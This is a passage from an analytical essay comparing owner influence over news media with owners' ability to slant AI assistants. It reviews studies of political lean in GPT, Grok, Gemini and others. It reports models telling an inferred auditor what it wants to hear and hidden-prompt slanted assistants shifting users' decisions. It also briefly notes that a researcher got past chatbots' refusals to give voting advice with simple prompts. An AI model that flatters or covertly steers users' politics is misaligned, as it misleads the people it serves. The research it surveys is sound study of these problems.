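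Italian viewers had two advantages over Sinclair's viewers, because a change of government is front-page news and people on the left had an obvious alternative. Yet viewers partly sorted themselves by political view, with the main channel losing those who disagreed with its new slant and gaining others who liked it. That gave those in charge little reason to reverse course.

Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) studied Italy's switch from analogue to digital television, which increased the number of free channels about tenfold. Different parts of the country switched on different dates between 2008 and 2012. Among people with digital television, the audience of the channels Berlusconi controlled fell by 19 percent between the elections of 2008 and 2010. By comparing places that had switched with places that had not, Barone and colleagues estimated that digital television reduced his coalition's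 vote share by between 5.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

This is some of the strongest evidence that rivals can reduce an owner's influence. Viewers didn't have to be looking for different politics, since a new film channel would also draw them away from the evening news. But the finding is about how many people Berlusconi's channels reached, and it doesn't show that the channels became less slanted.

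The Italian result is also evidence against the idea that people will correct for a slant they know about. Italians knew who controlled their television. If they had fully discounted what they heard on it, reducing their exposure would not have changed so many votes. In Xiang and Sarvary's model, readers who know an outlet's stance can infer the truth, but many Italian viewers apparently did not.

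### France, where the staff could have resisted

Vincent Bolloré, a French billionaire, took control of the media group Vivendi in 2015, and with it the television channels Canal+, C8 and I-Télé, a 24-hour news channel that he later renamed CNews. In *Hosting Media Bias*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2024) tracked who appeared on 2.1 million French television and radio shows between 2002 and 2020. They classified politicians and other politically active guests by their leaning, then compared Bolloré's channels with the rest.

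In the first two years or so, the radical right's share of political guests' speaking time rose by 2 percentage points on his channels relative to the others. From September 2017 to August 2019, the increase was 5.3 points, or about 70 percent of the radical right's 7.6 percent share on the other channels. CNews changed most. In an earlier version of the study, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2022) found that the radical right's share there rose by nearly 15 points between 2013–14, when it was 7.4 percent, and 2019–20.

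To prevent this, French regulators require each broadcaster to give political parties balanced speaking time, but during these years they counted only politicians. When Cagé and colleagues also included essayists, activists and think-tank commentators, they found a larger shift on Bolloré's channels. CEPR's *Preserving media pluralism* describes a later court ruling that required the French regulator, Arcom, to reconsider its decision not to act against CNews. A rule that covers one way of slanting content may encourage an owner to use another, and the owner of an assistant has several available.

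Journalists could also have resisted the change in slant, since many hosts on these channels choose their own guests. I-Télé's staff held a major strike in October 2016 over the new editorial line. Many hosts also left, and the chance that a host would still be on the same channel a year later fell by 15 percentage points, from a baseline of 51 percent. Most of those who left did not reappear on any other channel in the data, which suggests that leaving damaged their careers.

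Those who stayed mostly adapted. The radical right's share of speaking time on their shows rose by 3.2 points, so Bolloré did not need to replace everybody. In *Political Bias in the Media*, Cagé, Hengel and colleagues (2025) added data on journalists' salaries and found that this compliance cost the new owner almost nothing, which they attributed to journalists' weak bargaining position in a struggling industry. Engineers at AI companies may be in a stronger position, but an owner who can edit a system prompt needs the cooperation of far fewer people.

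Speaking time doesn't measure how many viewers Bolloré lost because of the shift, and an owner with other business interests may not judge a channel by its audience alone. ThePrint quoted Stéphane Sitbon-Gomez, head of programming at the public broadcaster France Télévisions, who accused Bolloré of attacking public broadcasting in the hope that a far-right government would reward him with more licences. Bolloré denies being at war with public broadcasters.

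### Newspapers with a new owner

Murdoch bought The Wall Street Journal in August 2007. Archer and Clinton (2017), in *Changing Owners, Changing Content*, read every weekday front-page story and editorial in the Journal and The New York Times from 2007, 2008 and three months of 2004. The share of the Journal's front-page stories that were about politics rose from 30 percent before the sale to 47 percent after it. At the Times, a competitor covering the same events, the share rose only from 60 to 67 percent.

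When Archer and Clinton left out every story about candidates or campaigns, the Journal's share still rose from 29 to 46 percent, so the 2008 presidential election doesn't explain the difference. The number of political editorials hardly changed relative to the Times, but both papers' editorials were already overwhelmingly political.

These figures measure how much politics the Journal covered, not which side it favoured, and they don't explain why Murdoch wanted more of it. The paper's circulation held steady from 2007 to 2008 while the Times lost 3.6 percent, so he may have seen that readers would accept or even like more politics. He had offered 67 percent more than the market price of the company's shares, which an owner might do either to gain influence or because he expected to run the business better.

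Other owners have intervened in coverage of their own interests. Archer and Clinton recount that after the casino billionaire Sheldon Adelson bought the Las Vegas Review-Journal in 2015, the paper restricted its journalists' freedom to cover his business, legal and political affairs. Reporters and editors left. Interventions can also be almost invisible to outsiders. Between 1956 and 1962, New York Times publisher Arthur Hays Sulzberger sent the paper's top editor 156 suggestions for stories, and the editor sometimes passed on Sulzberger's memos as his own.

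### The Washington Post's cancelled subscriptions

Readers of The Washington Post reacted much more strongly to a decision by its owner. Eleven days before the November 2024 presidential election, the paper announced that it would not endorse a candidate. Its journalists reported that the editorial staff had drafted an endorsement of Kamala Harris and that the owner, Jeff Bezos, had decided against publishing one. NPR reported that more than 200,000 people cancelled their digital subscriptions within three days, and soon raised the figure to 250,000, about a tenth of the paper's paying readers.

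Bezos defended the decision as a way to increase readers' trust in the paper. In February 2025 he announced that the opinion pages would support personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to other publications. The opinion editor resigned, and NPR reported another 75,000 cancellations within days.

If each of the first 250,000 subscribers to cancel was worth $100 a year, which is only a guess, the Post lost $25 million a year. That happens to be close to the $24 million that Gentzkow and Shapiro's estimates imply for half a standard deviation of slant at a paper the size of the Post in 2004. A company that depended on the paper's profits would take such a loss seriously, but it is only about 0.01 percent of a $200 billion fortune.

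Nearly all the conditions for competition to discipline the owner were in place. Readers knew what he had done, many of them hated it, they had other newspapers to choose from, and they could cancel in a few minutes. But for him, the loss did not outweigh whatever he wanted from the decision. At Sinclair's stations, the process probably failed at the start, because viewers had little chance to notice that anything had changed.

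The Post's case is also unusual because it involved a single public decision about the opinion pages. If Bezos had quietly asked for slightly gentler coverage of one candidate, readers would have had no announcement to react to. The cancellations are therefore better evidence about how readers respond to an owner's visible interference than about how they respond to slant in the news.

Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the Los Angeles Times, blocked the newspaper's endorsement in the same month. *Billionaires and local news* (2024) had used his purchase of the newspaper to study owners it called "civic-minded", so an owner with that reputation can evidently still intervene later.

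### Why owners seem to matter so little in newspapers overall

Gentzkow and Shapiro found that readers' politics explained 22 percent of the variation in newspaper slant and owners only 4 percent. Their study measured how much owners matter across the whole industry, while the takeover studies measured how much a particular owner can change, so the results can differ without contradicting each other.

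Owners can have a small effect on average even if a few of them make a big difference. Suppose 5 newspapers in every 100 have an owner who shifts their slant by a full standard deviation, and all the other owners leave it alone. Owners would then explain 0.05 × 0.95 of the variation in slant, or just under 5 percent. A researcher would correctly report that owners explain very little, even though the news in those five papers had changed as much, relative to other papers, as the news on the ten stations Sinclair bought.

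Researchers also tend to study takeovers by people with well-known politics, such as Murdoch and Bolloré, so the published cases overstate what an ordinary buyer would do. The comparison of three television companies is valuable because it includes two owners that attracted little attention. One made no significant changes, and the other did the opposite of Sinclair. Averaging all three would have suggested that ownership has almost no effect on local coverage.

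The newspaper average is therefore a poor guide for assistants. A handful of companies run the leading assistants, and the aims of the people who control those companies are what matter.

When a conservative owner buys papers in conservative towns, researchers who compare newspapers at a single moment will tend to attribute the papers' slant to their readers. Studies of takeovers can better isolate the owner's influence. The town is the same before and after the sale, so a sudden change in coverage suggests that the new owner caused it.

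Takeover studies may catch an owner before the audience has had time to respond. A new owner might slant the news, lose some of the audience over several years and gradually retreat. The longer studies give little support to this idea. Sinclair's cut in local coverage was larger in the third year than in the first, and the radical right's share of speaking time on Bolloré's channels kept growing. But neither study followed a takeover for decades, and most of the newspapers in the 2005 data had been adjusting to their readers for much longer than that.

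Payment may also explain part of the difference. Newspaper readers paid for each copy or subscription, so they regularly had reason to consider whether the paper was worth the money. American broadcast viewers pay nothing for a newscast and see it alongside other things they want to watch. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated that a newspaper whose slant was one standard deviation from the most profitable position lost 18 percent of its variable profit. After a shift of similar relative size, Sinclair's new stations lost perhaps 2.5 percent of their viewers. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation means something different in each industry and audience is not the same as profit, but it suggests that television owners have more freedom to slant the news.

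Payment alone doesn't determine how people react, though. Both papers had paying readers, but the Journal kept its readers while the Post lost large numbers of them. The Journal added politics to its front page gradually, and there is no sign that its readers objected. The Post's subscribers learned one afternoon that the owner had overruled the editors on something they cared about.

An assistant is closer to the local station in most of these respects. Many people use one for free, they get its politics mixed in with help on other things, and its owner can change its instructions without changing its name, appearance or everyday usefulness. The owner can also make that change everywhere at once, whereas Sinclair had to buy stations one market at a time.

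## How slanted the main assistants are and whether their owners made them so

Most tests find that the leading assistants lean left on American politics, though in one recent test Grok came out firmly on the right. How far they appear to lean depends heavily on the method. Researchers have given models political questionnaires, asked people from both parties to rate the models' answers, counted the arguments models offer for each side, and forced them to choose between candidates.

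### Political questionnaires

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek on three political questionnaires written for people. All six models scored left of centre on all three. Each model's answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 57 to 63 percent of 1,540 questions from Pew Research surveys.

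Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence in which the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican. On the 500 questions that divide the parties most, the share of answers closer to the Democrats' fell from 70–77 percent to 14–43 percent. When the claim was to be a progressive Democrat instead, the share rose to 85–93 percent.

The small leftward move suggests that the models were already answering as if to someone on the left. To check this, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person's identity wasn't given, the models named the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe the likely asker, they nearly always mentioned a researcher, a pollster or an academic. So a questionnaire partly measures how a model adapts to a presumed researcher, and ordinary users may get different answers.

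The quiz format also makes the results less reliable. Models may tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, so *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also collects free-text answers. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that rewording the prompts could shift a model's score significantly. Further training could too, and it made no difference whether the training text was political or neutral. A model's score also depends on where the quiz's designers put the centre, as Rozado points out in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*.

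A model's abstract opinions may also be a poor guide to what it would recommend in practice. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, put 75 questions from a Swiss voting guide to 66 models. Their answers agreed most with those of left-wing members of parliament and least with those of right-wing members. But when nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums, they looked centrist, and their votes were inconsistent across languages. Two of them voted no on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, whether progressive or conservative, which looks more like caution about change than left-wing politics.

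### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

For a test closer to what users see, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans judge the slant of the answers (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). The raters compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them, and made 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

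On 18 of the 30 questions, raters thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw more slant than Democrats, but the two groups agreed on its direction. Raters saw OpenAI's models as the most left-leaning, with about four times the perceived slant of Google's, and xAI's as the second most. On average, ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

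One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that it should, because the death penalty allows no second chance. The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and raters saw it as left-leaning. A Google model presented strong arguments from both sides and said that Americans had reached no consensus. Raters placed the answer from Amazon's Nova fairly far to the right.

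This method doesn't need an official definition of the centre, because the public's ratings define it. But Hall acknowledges that people may find a wrong answer neutral or a correct one biased. Raters can also miss omissions. Most Americans know the arguments about the death penalty well enough to notice when an answer leaves out half of them, but they would have much more trouble with an answer about spectrum auctions or foreign trade rules.

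Surveys this large are expensive, so companies have turned to AI judges. OpenAI and Anthropic both published studies in 2025 that used their own models to grade the answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall objects that such grades often differ from the public's, and that people are unlikely to trust a company's assessment of itself. There is also some evidence that models judge slant poorly. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they recognised 19.2 percent of far-left content but only 2 percent of far-right content.

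### Counting the arguments on each side

In June 2026 The Washington Post asked six models political questions and recorded whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table shows the results for four of them, taken from Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

| Model | Only left-leaning arguments | Both sides | Only right-leaning arguments |
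|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 93% | 0% |

The other two models also leaned left. DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70 percent of its answers, as The Decoder reported in *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as having conservative principles, did so in 50 percent.

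GPT-5.5 gave one purely right-leaning answer, which was 3 percent of its total, so each model probably answered about 30 questions. Grok would then have given roughly 12 purely left-leaning answers and 10 purely right-leaning ones. A difference of two answers is too small to show that Grok leans left, but GPT-5.5's 24-to-1 split is hard to attribute to chance.

According to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, the Post limited answers to 30 words. A model that would have mentioned both sides in a longer reply might therefore look one-sided, though Gemini still included both. The Post also reached the models through the companies' APIs, which developers use to build models into their own software, so its results may not match what people see in the apps.

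Counting the sides an answer presents doesn't establish whether each should be included. The Decoder noted that some of the right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. Balance can also be badly misplaced. In February 2024, a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk tweeting memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and it said that was for each individual to judge, a problem Google quickly fixed.

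Slant can also be measured without deciding what a balanced answer looks like. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's responses to matching requests about left-wing and right-wing subjects. A model with a hidden left-wing lean might deflect a request to criticise Islam but carry out the matching request. The paper counts unequal effort, scrutiny or tone as bias, but not a strong opinion. Each response may be defensible by itself, so the bias shows only when many responses are compared. According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup*, no leading model did well on both of the test's measures, and the models tested included GPT-5.5, Gemini, Grok and Claude. The method depends on finding requests that truly match, which is difficult when the two sides of an issue aren't equivalent.

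### Forcing a model to pick a candidate

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 races. It let both models search the web, told them to name one candidate and not to hedge, and repeated each question three times. 林 recalculated the results from Convovo's published data.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
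|---|---|---|
| Total answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Picked the Democrat | 1,082 | 86 |
| Picked the Republican | 29 | 952 |
| Declined to choose | 313 | 375 |

Among answers that named a Democrat or a Republican, GPT picked the Democrat 97 percent of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92 percent of the time. Among all answers, including refusals, the shares are 75 percent for GPT and 66 percent for Grok.

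GPT usually chose Democrats and Grok usually chose Republicans, even in districts where most voters favor the other party. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, while Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Grok chose the Democrat more often when the Republican candidate faced a controversy, such as allegations of sexual harassment.

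These percentages measure how consistently a model picks one party's candidates, not how strongly it favors them. A model forced to choose will pick the Democrat every time if it rates every Democrat slightly higher, just as it would if it rated every Republican unfit for office.

The question also contained no information about the voter. In *LLMs as voting advice machines*, models advised voters who had first described their own politics. With that information, Grok 4.1 Fast split its recommendations almost evenly between the parties, at 45 and 48 percent. Refusal rates ranged from 7 percent for Grok to 92 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. Any ranking that leaves out refusals won't show that some assistants hardly ever give this kind of advice.

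OpenAI replied that Convovo had tested a developer API with a prompt that demanded a recommendation, and that ChatGPT declines to tell people how to vote. In Convovo's own tests, the consumer apps for both models did refuse to answer. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, later got around those refusals with simple prompts and received broadly similar recommendations. He also argued that the lean could affect answers to less direct questions, such as which election issues matter most.

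*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) gives OpenAI's reply more weight. In the last four days before and during the election, 160 users in five states asked ChatGPT about it from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations switched on and off. ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, mostly through what they emphasised. That is far less than the swing Törnberg and Schimmel produced by announcing the asker's politics. But this comparison measures only the effect of memory, so it wouldn't detect a slant that was also present with memory off.

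### What the models found on the web

GPT was more likely to look up candidates' positions on health care and abortion, while Grok more often looked up their positions on immigration, taxes, crime and energy. GPT sometimes searched for the Democrat but not the Republican opponent; Grok more often searched for both.

Their sources also differed. Grok's results included a conservative Christian voter guide in 39 percent of answers, the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23 percent, and X in 41 percent. Grok also used nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit, and OpenAI has content deals with the last three. Such deals could therefore affect an assistant's politics even if no one signed them for political reasons.

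With web search off and the candidates' names supplied, GPT picked 24 Democrats and one Republican in 30 races, while Grok named only three candidates, all Democrats. Three picks are too few to show much about the underlying model, but they give no sign that Grok's Republican lean was built into it. The lean apparently came from Grok's searches, the extra text that Convovo couldn't see, or both.

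An owner could produce that lean by writing the hidden text or by favouring certain sites. It could also arise unplanned, because a search for whom to vote for tends to turn up voter guides, and advocacy groups are more likely than news agencies to publish guides that name a candidate. But GPT had access to the same web and returned different sources, so this tendency alone can't explain the gap between them.

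### What would show an owner's hand

A general lean to the left is weak evidence that any particular owner caused it, because assistants from companies with very different owners share it. According to Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall said they aimed to measure how users perceive a model's default slant, not to assess companies' motives. Better evidence would be answers that change soon after an owner intervenes, or that differ from rivals' answers on a subject the owner is known to care about.

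OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, historically gave money to Democrats but has supported more Republicans in recent years. He said he would not put money into the 2026 elections. If OpenAI's model followed his politics, its picks should have become more mixed. Bot Mutiny noted that TechCrunch's report on the Convovo study presented no evidence that political donations had shaped either model's answers.

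Training data is a more likely source. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had historically leaned left and blamed the data, according to Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*. Meta said it aimed to remove the bias, and Llama 4 Maverick had the mildest left-wing score of Törnberg and Schimmel's six models on the Political Compass test. Meta's efforts may explain that score, but researchers had already found in 2023 that an earlier Llama model gave the most right-leaning responses, so the difference may be older than those efforts.

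A company may have chosen to keep a slant it didn't intend to create. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that a simple instruction to be neutral significantly reduced the slant people perceived, and Gemini's results show that a company can release a model that usually presents both sides. So if a provider's assistant remains one-sided, the provider either hasn't noticed, has decided that balance would sacrifice too much accuracy or usefulness, or is content with the slant. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is true.

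### Grok and its owner's aims

Musk has promoted Grok as a "truth-seeking" alternative to "woke" AI, and xAI has publicly changed Grok's instructions. Yet Grok has leaned left for much of its history, contrary to Musk's stated aim.

| When | Test | Where Grok stood |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ratings by Americans | Second most left-leaning of eight companies |
| Late summer 2025 | The same test with newer models | Most left-leaning |
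| June 2026 | Arguments on each side | 40% only left, 33% only right |
| October 2026 | Forced vote with web search | Republican in 92% of main-party picks |
| October 2026 | Forced vote without web search | Declined in 27 of 30 races, Democrat in the rest |

Most of the table's rows come from different tests, so they are not good evidence of a gradual shift to the right. Only the two rounds of ratings used the same method, and Grok moved to the left between them. Conservatives were still complaining about Grok in November 2025, as in PJ Media's *Grok Recommends Voting Democrat When Given Sample Ballots* (2025).

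The late-summer result is puzzling, because xAI's edits that July had moved more than half of Grok's answers to the right in the New York Times's test. The two tests used different questions, so both results could be correct. The edits may also have affected only the public Grok, because xAI made them in the system prompt, and researchers who access the model another way may not get the same prompt.

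Those edits are the best evidence that an owner deliberately moved an assistant's politics. Soon after xAI changed the instructions, the answers moved in the direction Musk had asked for.

Grok 4's habit of looking up Musk's opinions in July 2025 is harder to interpret. No published instruction explained it. A version of the system prompt reproduced in *Don't Change My View* (2025) instructs Grok to trust its own knowledge and values and not to adopt an identity defined by others, "even if search results are about Grok". This looks like a fix for a model that had been searching the web to determine which views to express. If so, the deference to Musk may have been an accident, though it would still have given him influence over the answers while it lasted.

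The same prompt allowed Grok to give a non-partisan view when a user demanded a partisan answer to a subjective political question. A year later, Grok 4.7 complied with Convovo's demand for a name in about three-quarters of its answers. That was a newer model reached through the API, where the instruction may not apply, but the result shows that a published prompt can be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere.

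In the Post's test, Grok gave only right-leaning arguments on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public position. The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had intervened on at least some topics. An unusual answer on one of the owner's favourite subjects is better evidence of intervention than an overall average. Still, about ten of Grok's answers were purely right-leaning, and Musk has public views on many subjects, so a match on one of them could be a coincidence.

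Gab's Arya may help explain why Grok stayed on the left for so long. Gab, like Musk, wanted a conservative model but ended up with one that usually argued for the left. The Decoder suggested that Grok had learned from the same data as other chatbots, or even from their output. If so, the difficulty of retraining a model's politics held Musk back in 2025 more than any fear of losing users to a rival. This restraint weakens as companies get better at steering their models, and it may already be easier to steer what a model reads on the web than to change what it learned in training.

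### Grokipedia and the politicians Musk backs

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by xAI's model, allows a more direct test of whether Musk's allies get special treatment. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of American politicians with Wikipedia's. For each sentence, a program estimated how likely its writer was to support conservatives or liberals.

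For example, Wikipedia simply reports that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed an abortion ban in 2019, while Grokipedia introduces the signing by calling him a "longstanding pro-life advocate". The program rated Grokipedia's sentence as almost certainly written by a supporter of conservatives, and Wikipedia's as almost certainly not.

In February 2026, 89 percent of Republicans' biographies were further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, while Democrats' had barely moved on average. When Koch and Posztos used politicians' voting records in Congress, they found that Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most conservative politicians to the right and those of the most liberal to the left. This differs from the favouritism that the party figures suggest. For the same difference in voting record between two politicians, the apparent politics of the author differed about twice as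 much on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. One explanation is that the model writes about each politician as that politician's supporters would.

Koch and Posztos then looked at 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee, America PAC, had spent at least $100,000. Their biographies had shifted right by 0.172 on the study's scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without the PAC's money. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the data rule out an extra shift for Musk's candidates larger than half the shift for other Republicans.

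This is good evidence against crude favouritism, though a smaller bonus could have gone undetected. It doesn't show that Grokipedia is neutral, because a politician in the exact middle of the voting scale still came out 0.067 further right there than in Wikipedia, which may have a slant of its own. The program also can't fully distinguish an article that takes a politician's side from one that describes the politician's views at greater length.

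Grokipedia's choice of sources also raises doubts. Hal Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that it cited the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times and the white nationalist forum Stormfront 42 times, as DiResta recounts in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*. Wikipedia didn't cite InfoWars at all.

### Governments and national politics

Tests on American politics could miss any slant in DeepSeek's models on subjects such as Taiwan. Americans rated its models close to neutral in 2025, and in the Post's test its newer model was among the furthest to the left. Both tests covered American politics, a subject on which a Chinese company has no obvious reason to take sides. China's 2023 rules for public AI services require providers to uphold "core socialist values", and the pressure to slant is strongest on China's own leadership, history and territorial claims.

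When a government requires a slant, the owner's preferences hardly matter, and switching to a domestic rival doesn't help because the same law binds them all. Users abroad can switch to an assistant from another country if they suspect they need one, but that assistant may have its own national bias, as Bladon and Bent's small comparison suggested.

The American government has used its buying power instead. A 2025 executive order limited federal purchases to models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* notes that the order lists "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism as examples of ideological bias. A provider that changed its answers on those subjects to keep government contracts would be acting for profit, whatever its owner believed. Many providers want these contracts, so competition for them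 could push several assistants in the same direction.

Companies also have interests of their own to protect. Finke and Casper's study of how models treat their own makers' controversies comes closest to testing whether companies slant their assistants for this reason, but it too did not establish whether any slant was intentional. Rivals' assistants probably do offset each other on these controversies, because OpenAI, for example, has no reason to protect xAI from a scandal. The companies have less reason to disagree about a law that would burden all of them.

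### Whether the slants cancel out

The Post's figures imply that all four models leaned left on balance in mid-2026. The share of purely left-leaning answers exceeded the share of purely right-leaning ones by 77 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 43 for Claude, and 7 each for Grok and Gemini, so no mixture of the four could bring the net lean below 7 points. Collina and colleagues' guarantee likewise fails when the bias is shared, although a model's answers are only a rough guide to its owner's aims.

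Grok and Gemini have the same net lean, but Gemini usually includes both sides in one answer, while Grok gives only one side nearly three times out of four. Grok leans left on some questions and right on others, so its slants cancel out in the average but not for someone who asks about one subject.

In Convovo's test, GPT and Grok slanted in opposite directions. Someone who took 47 percent of their recommendations from GPT and 53 percent from Grok would end up with about as many Democrats as Republicans. But that balance is of little use in any single race. The two models agreed on fewer than one race in ten, so a voter who consulted both would usually learn only that one favoured the Democrat and the other the Republican. The models' reasons would be more helpful than their picks, because the two had researched different issues.

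Opposing slants among providers' assistants may also disappear when the assistants have information about the user. All six models that Törnberg and Schimmel tested moved right of centre on the Pew questions when the user identified as a conservative Republican. If assistants treat real users that way, all six could agree with a conservative and give a progressive the opposite answers. The study of ChatGPT accounts found only a small effect, which suggests that memory alone doesn't yet cause this.

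The pattern also varies by topic. On transgender rights, a user in 2026 could get a right-leaning answer from Grok and compare it with its rivals' answers. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades, so a user who compared only those two would not have found an argument for it.

The Post also asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Five of the six models, including the two their owners had marketed to conservatives, offered no argument in favour. Only Google's Gemini did, suggesting that new territory could strengthen the economy. This shows that competing products can leave out the same argument, and a user looking for it would have had to know to ask Gemini, though many people would consider the omission good judgement rather than slant.

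## Whether users notice slant and whether they want it

Convovo tested how GPT and Grok would vote by asking each model about 479 races three times. Ordinary users see only their own conversations, which can make slant harder to notice than in a newspaper, where critics, rivals and readers on the other side can all examine the same edition. An assistant answers each person privately, words the answer differently the next time, and may adjust it to what that person has already said.

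Suppose an assistant favours the left in 60 percent of its political answers and the right in 40 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a user would have to record about 190 answers to tell it apart from an assistant that favours each side equally often. At one political question a week, that would take nearly four years, and the provider would probably have replaced the model several times by then. A user could detect a slant as strong as GPT's in the forced votes within six or seven questions, but only by asking about that many races.

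### What regular users believe about chatbots

Many regular users don't suspect a slant. *Action, Ease & Personalization* (Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation Center for News, Technology & Innovation, reports interviews with 53 people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least once a week and followed the news. Some worried about bias, while others thought chatbots less biased than other sources. Several Americans considered chatbots unbiased because they draw on news sources with different points of view, and one said that chatbots "don't have an opinion". Many of the Indian interviewees saw them as neutral aggregators, and one called them "nothing but a library".

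Neither the worried people nor the trusting ones knew much about how chatbots produced their answers. Only one person wondered how much weight a chatbot gave each source. Most took links as a sign of accuracy and rarely opened them. That would help an owner who slants an assistant through its choice of sources, since every link could be genuine and users wouldn't see which sources had been left out.

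The interviews can't show how common these beliefs are. Columbia Journalism Review described 20 separate interviews in which people also called AI platforms less biased, but that sample is small too. Surveys suggest that users trust chatbots more than non-users do but are still unsure of their ability to judge what is true. The Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17 percent of non-users. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 24 percent of Americans who got news from chatbots found it easy to tell what was true.

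When the Center's interviewees checked an answer, it was usually because the stakes were high or the answer contradicted what they already thought. Their most common method was to ask a second chatbot the same question, which could expose an owner's slant. But users will tend to accept a slant that fits their beliefs and check one that offends them, so the owner's political opponents do most of the checking.

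Well over half of the interviewees remembered getting inaccurate information from a chatbot, but none described this as a reason to stop using one. They corrected the chatbot and kept using it, although the same people had little patience with news outlets they thought biased.

### Experiments with a hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues tested how a slanted assistant affects people who haven't been warned about the slant in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024). They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and had each talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions created the slant. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the assistant and then made a final decision.

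People moved towards the assistant's politics even when those differed from their own. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. The versions used much the same persuasive techniques and differed mainly in emphasis, with the conservative one focusing on safety and the sacrifices of veterans, and the liberal one on fairness and protecting vulnerable residents.

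In a second task, participants asked about obscure subjects such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. Four out of five began by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. The slanted versions again changed opinions, though not in every combination of party and topic. On policies that liberals usually support, the neutral version moved members of both parties to the left, and the liberal version moved them no further. Perhaps people like these policies once somebody explains them, or perhaps the neutral version had a slant that the researchers hadn't noticed.

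Afterwards, 54 percent of those who had talked to a slanted version said it was probably or definitely biased. That is low for a slant this heavy, and some of them may have suspected any chatbot of bias. They had also been asked directly about bias, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

Those who recognised the slant shifted as much as those who didn't. If that holds more generally, noticing slant protects users only if it makes them leave. But only about 100 people noticed, probably too few to detect a moderate difference, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

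DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, ran a stronger test of how suspicion affects persuasion. They had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a short message claiming that the model was biased against their party. The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28 percent, and those who read it argued back more.

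So a rival, politician or journalist who accuses an assistant of bias can reduce its owner's influence, even if most of it survives. But these participants were resisting corrections to false beliefs. The accusation made them more suspicious but no better at telling slanted claims from sound ones, and an owner could use the same tactic to discredit an honest competitor.

### What people say they prefer

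For competition to discourage slant, users who notice it must also dislike it. The best evidence that they do comes from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's survey, in which participants rated both the slant and the quality of the models' answers. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave "much higher" quality ratings to answers without a perceived slant.

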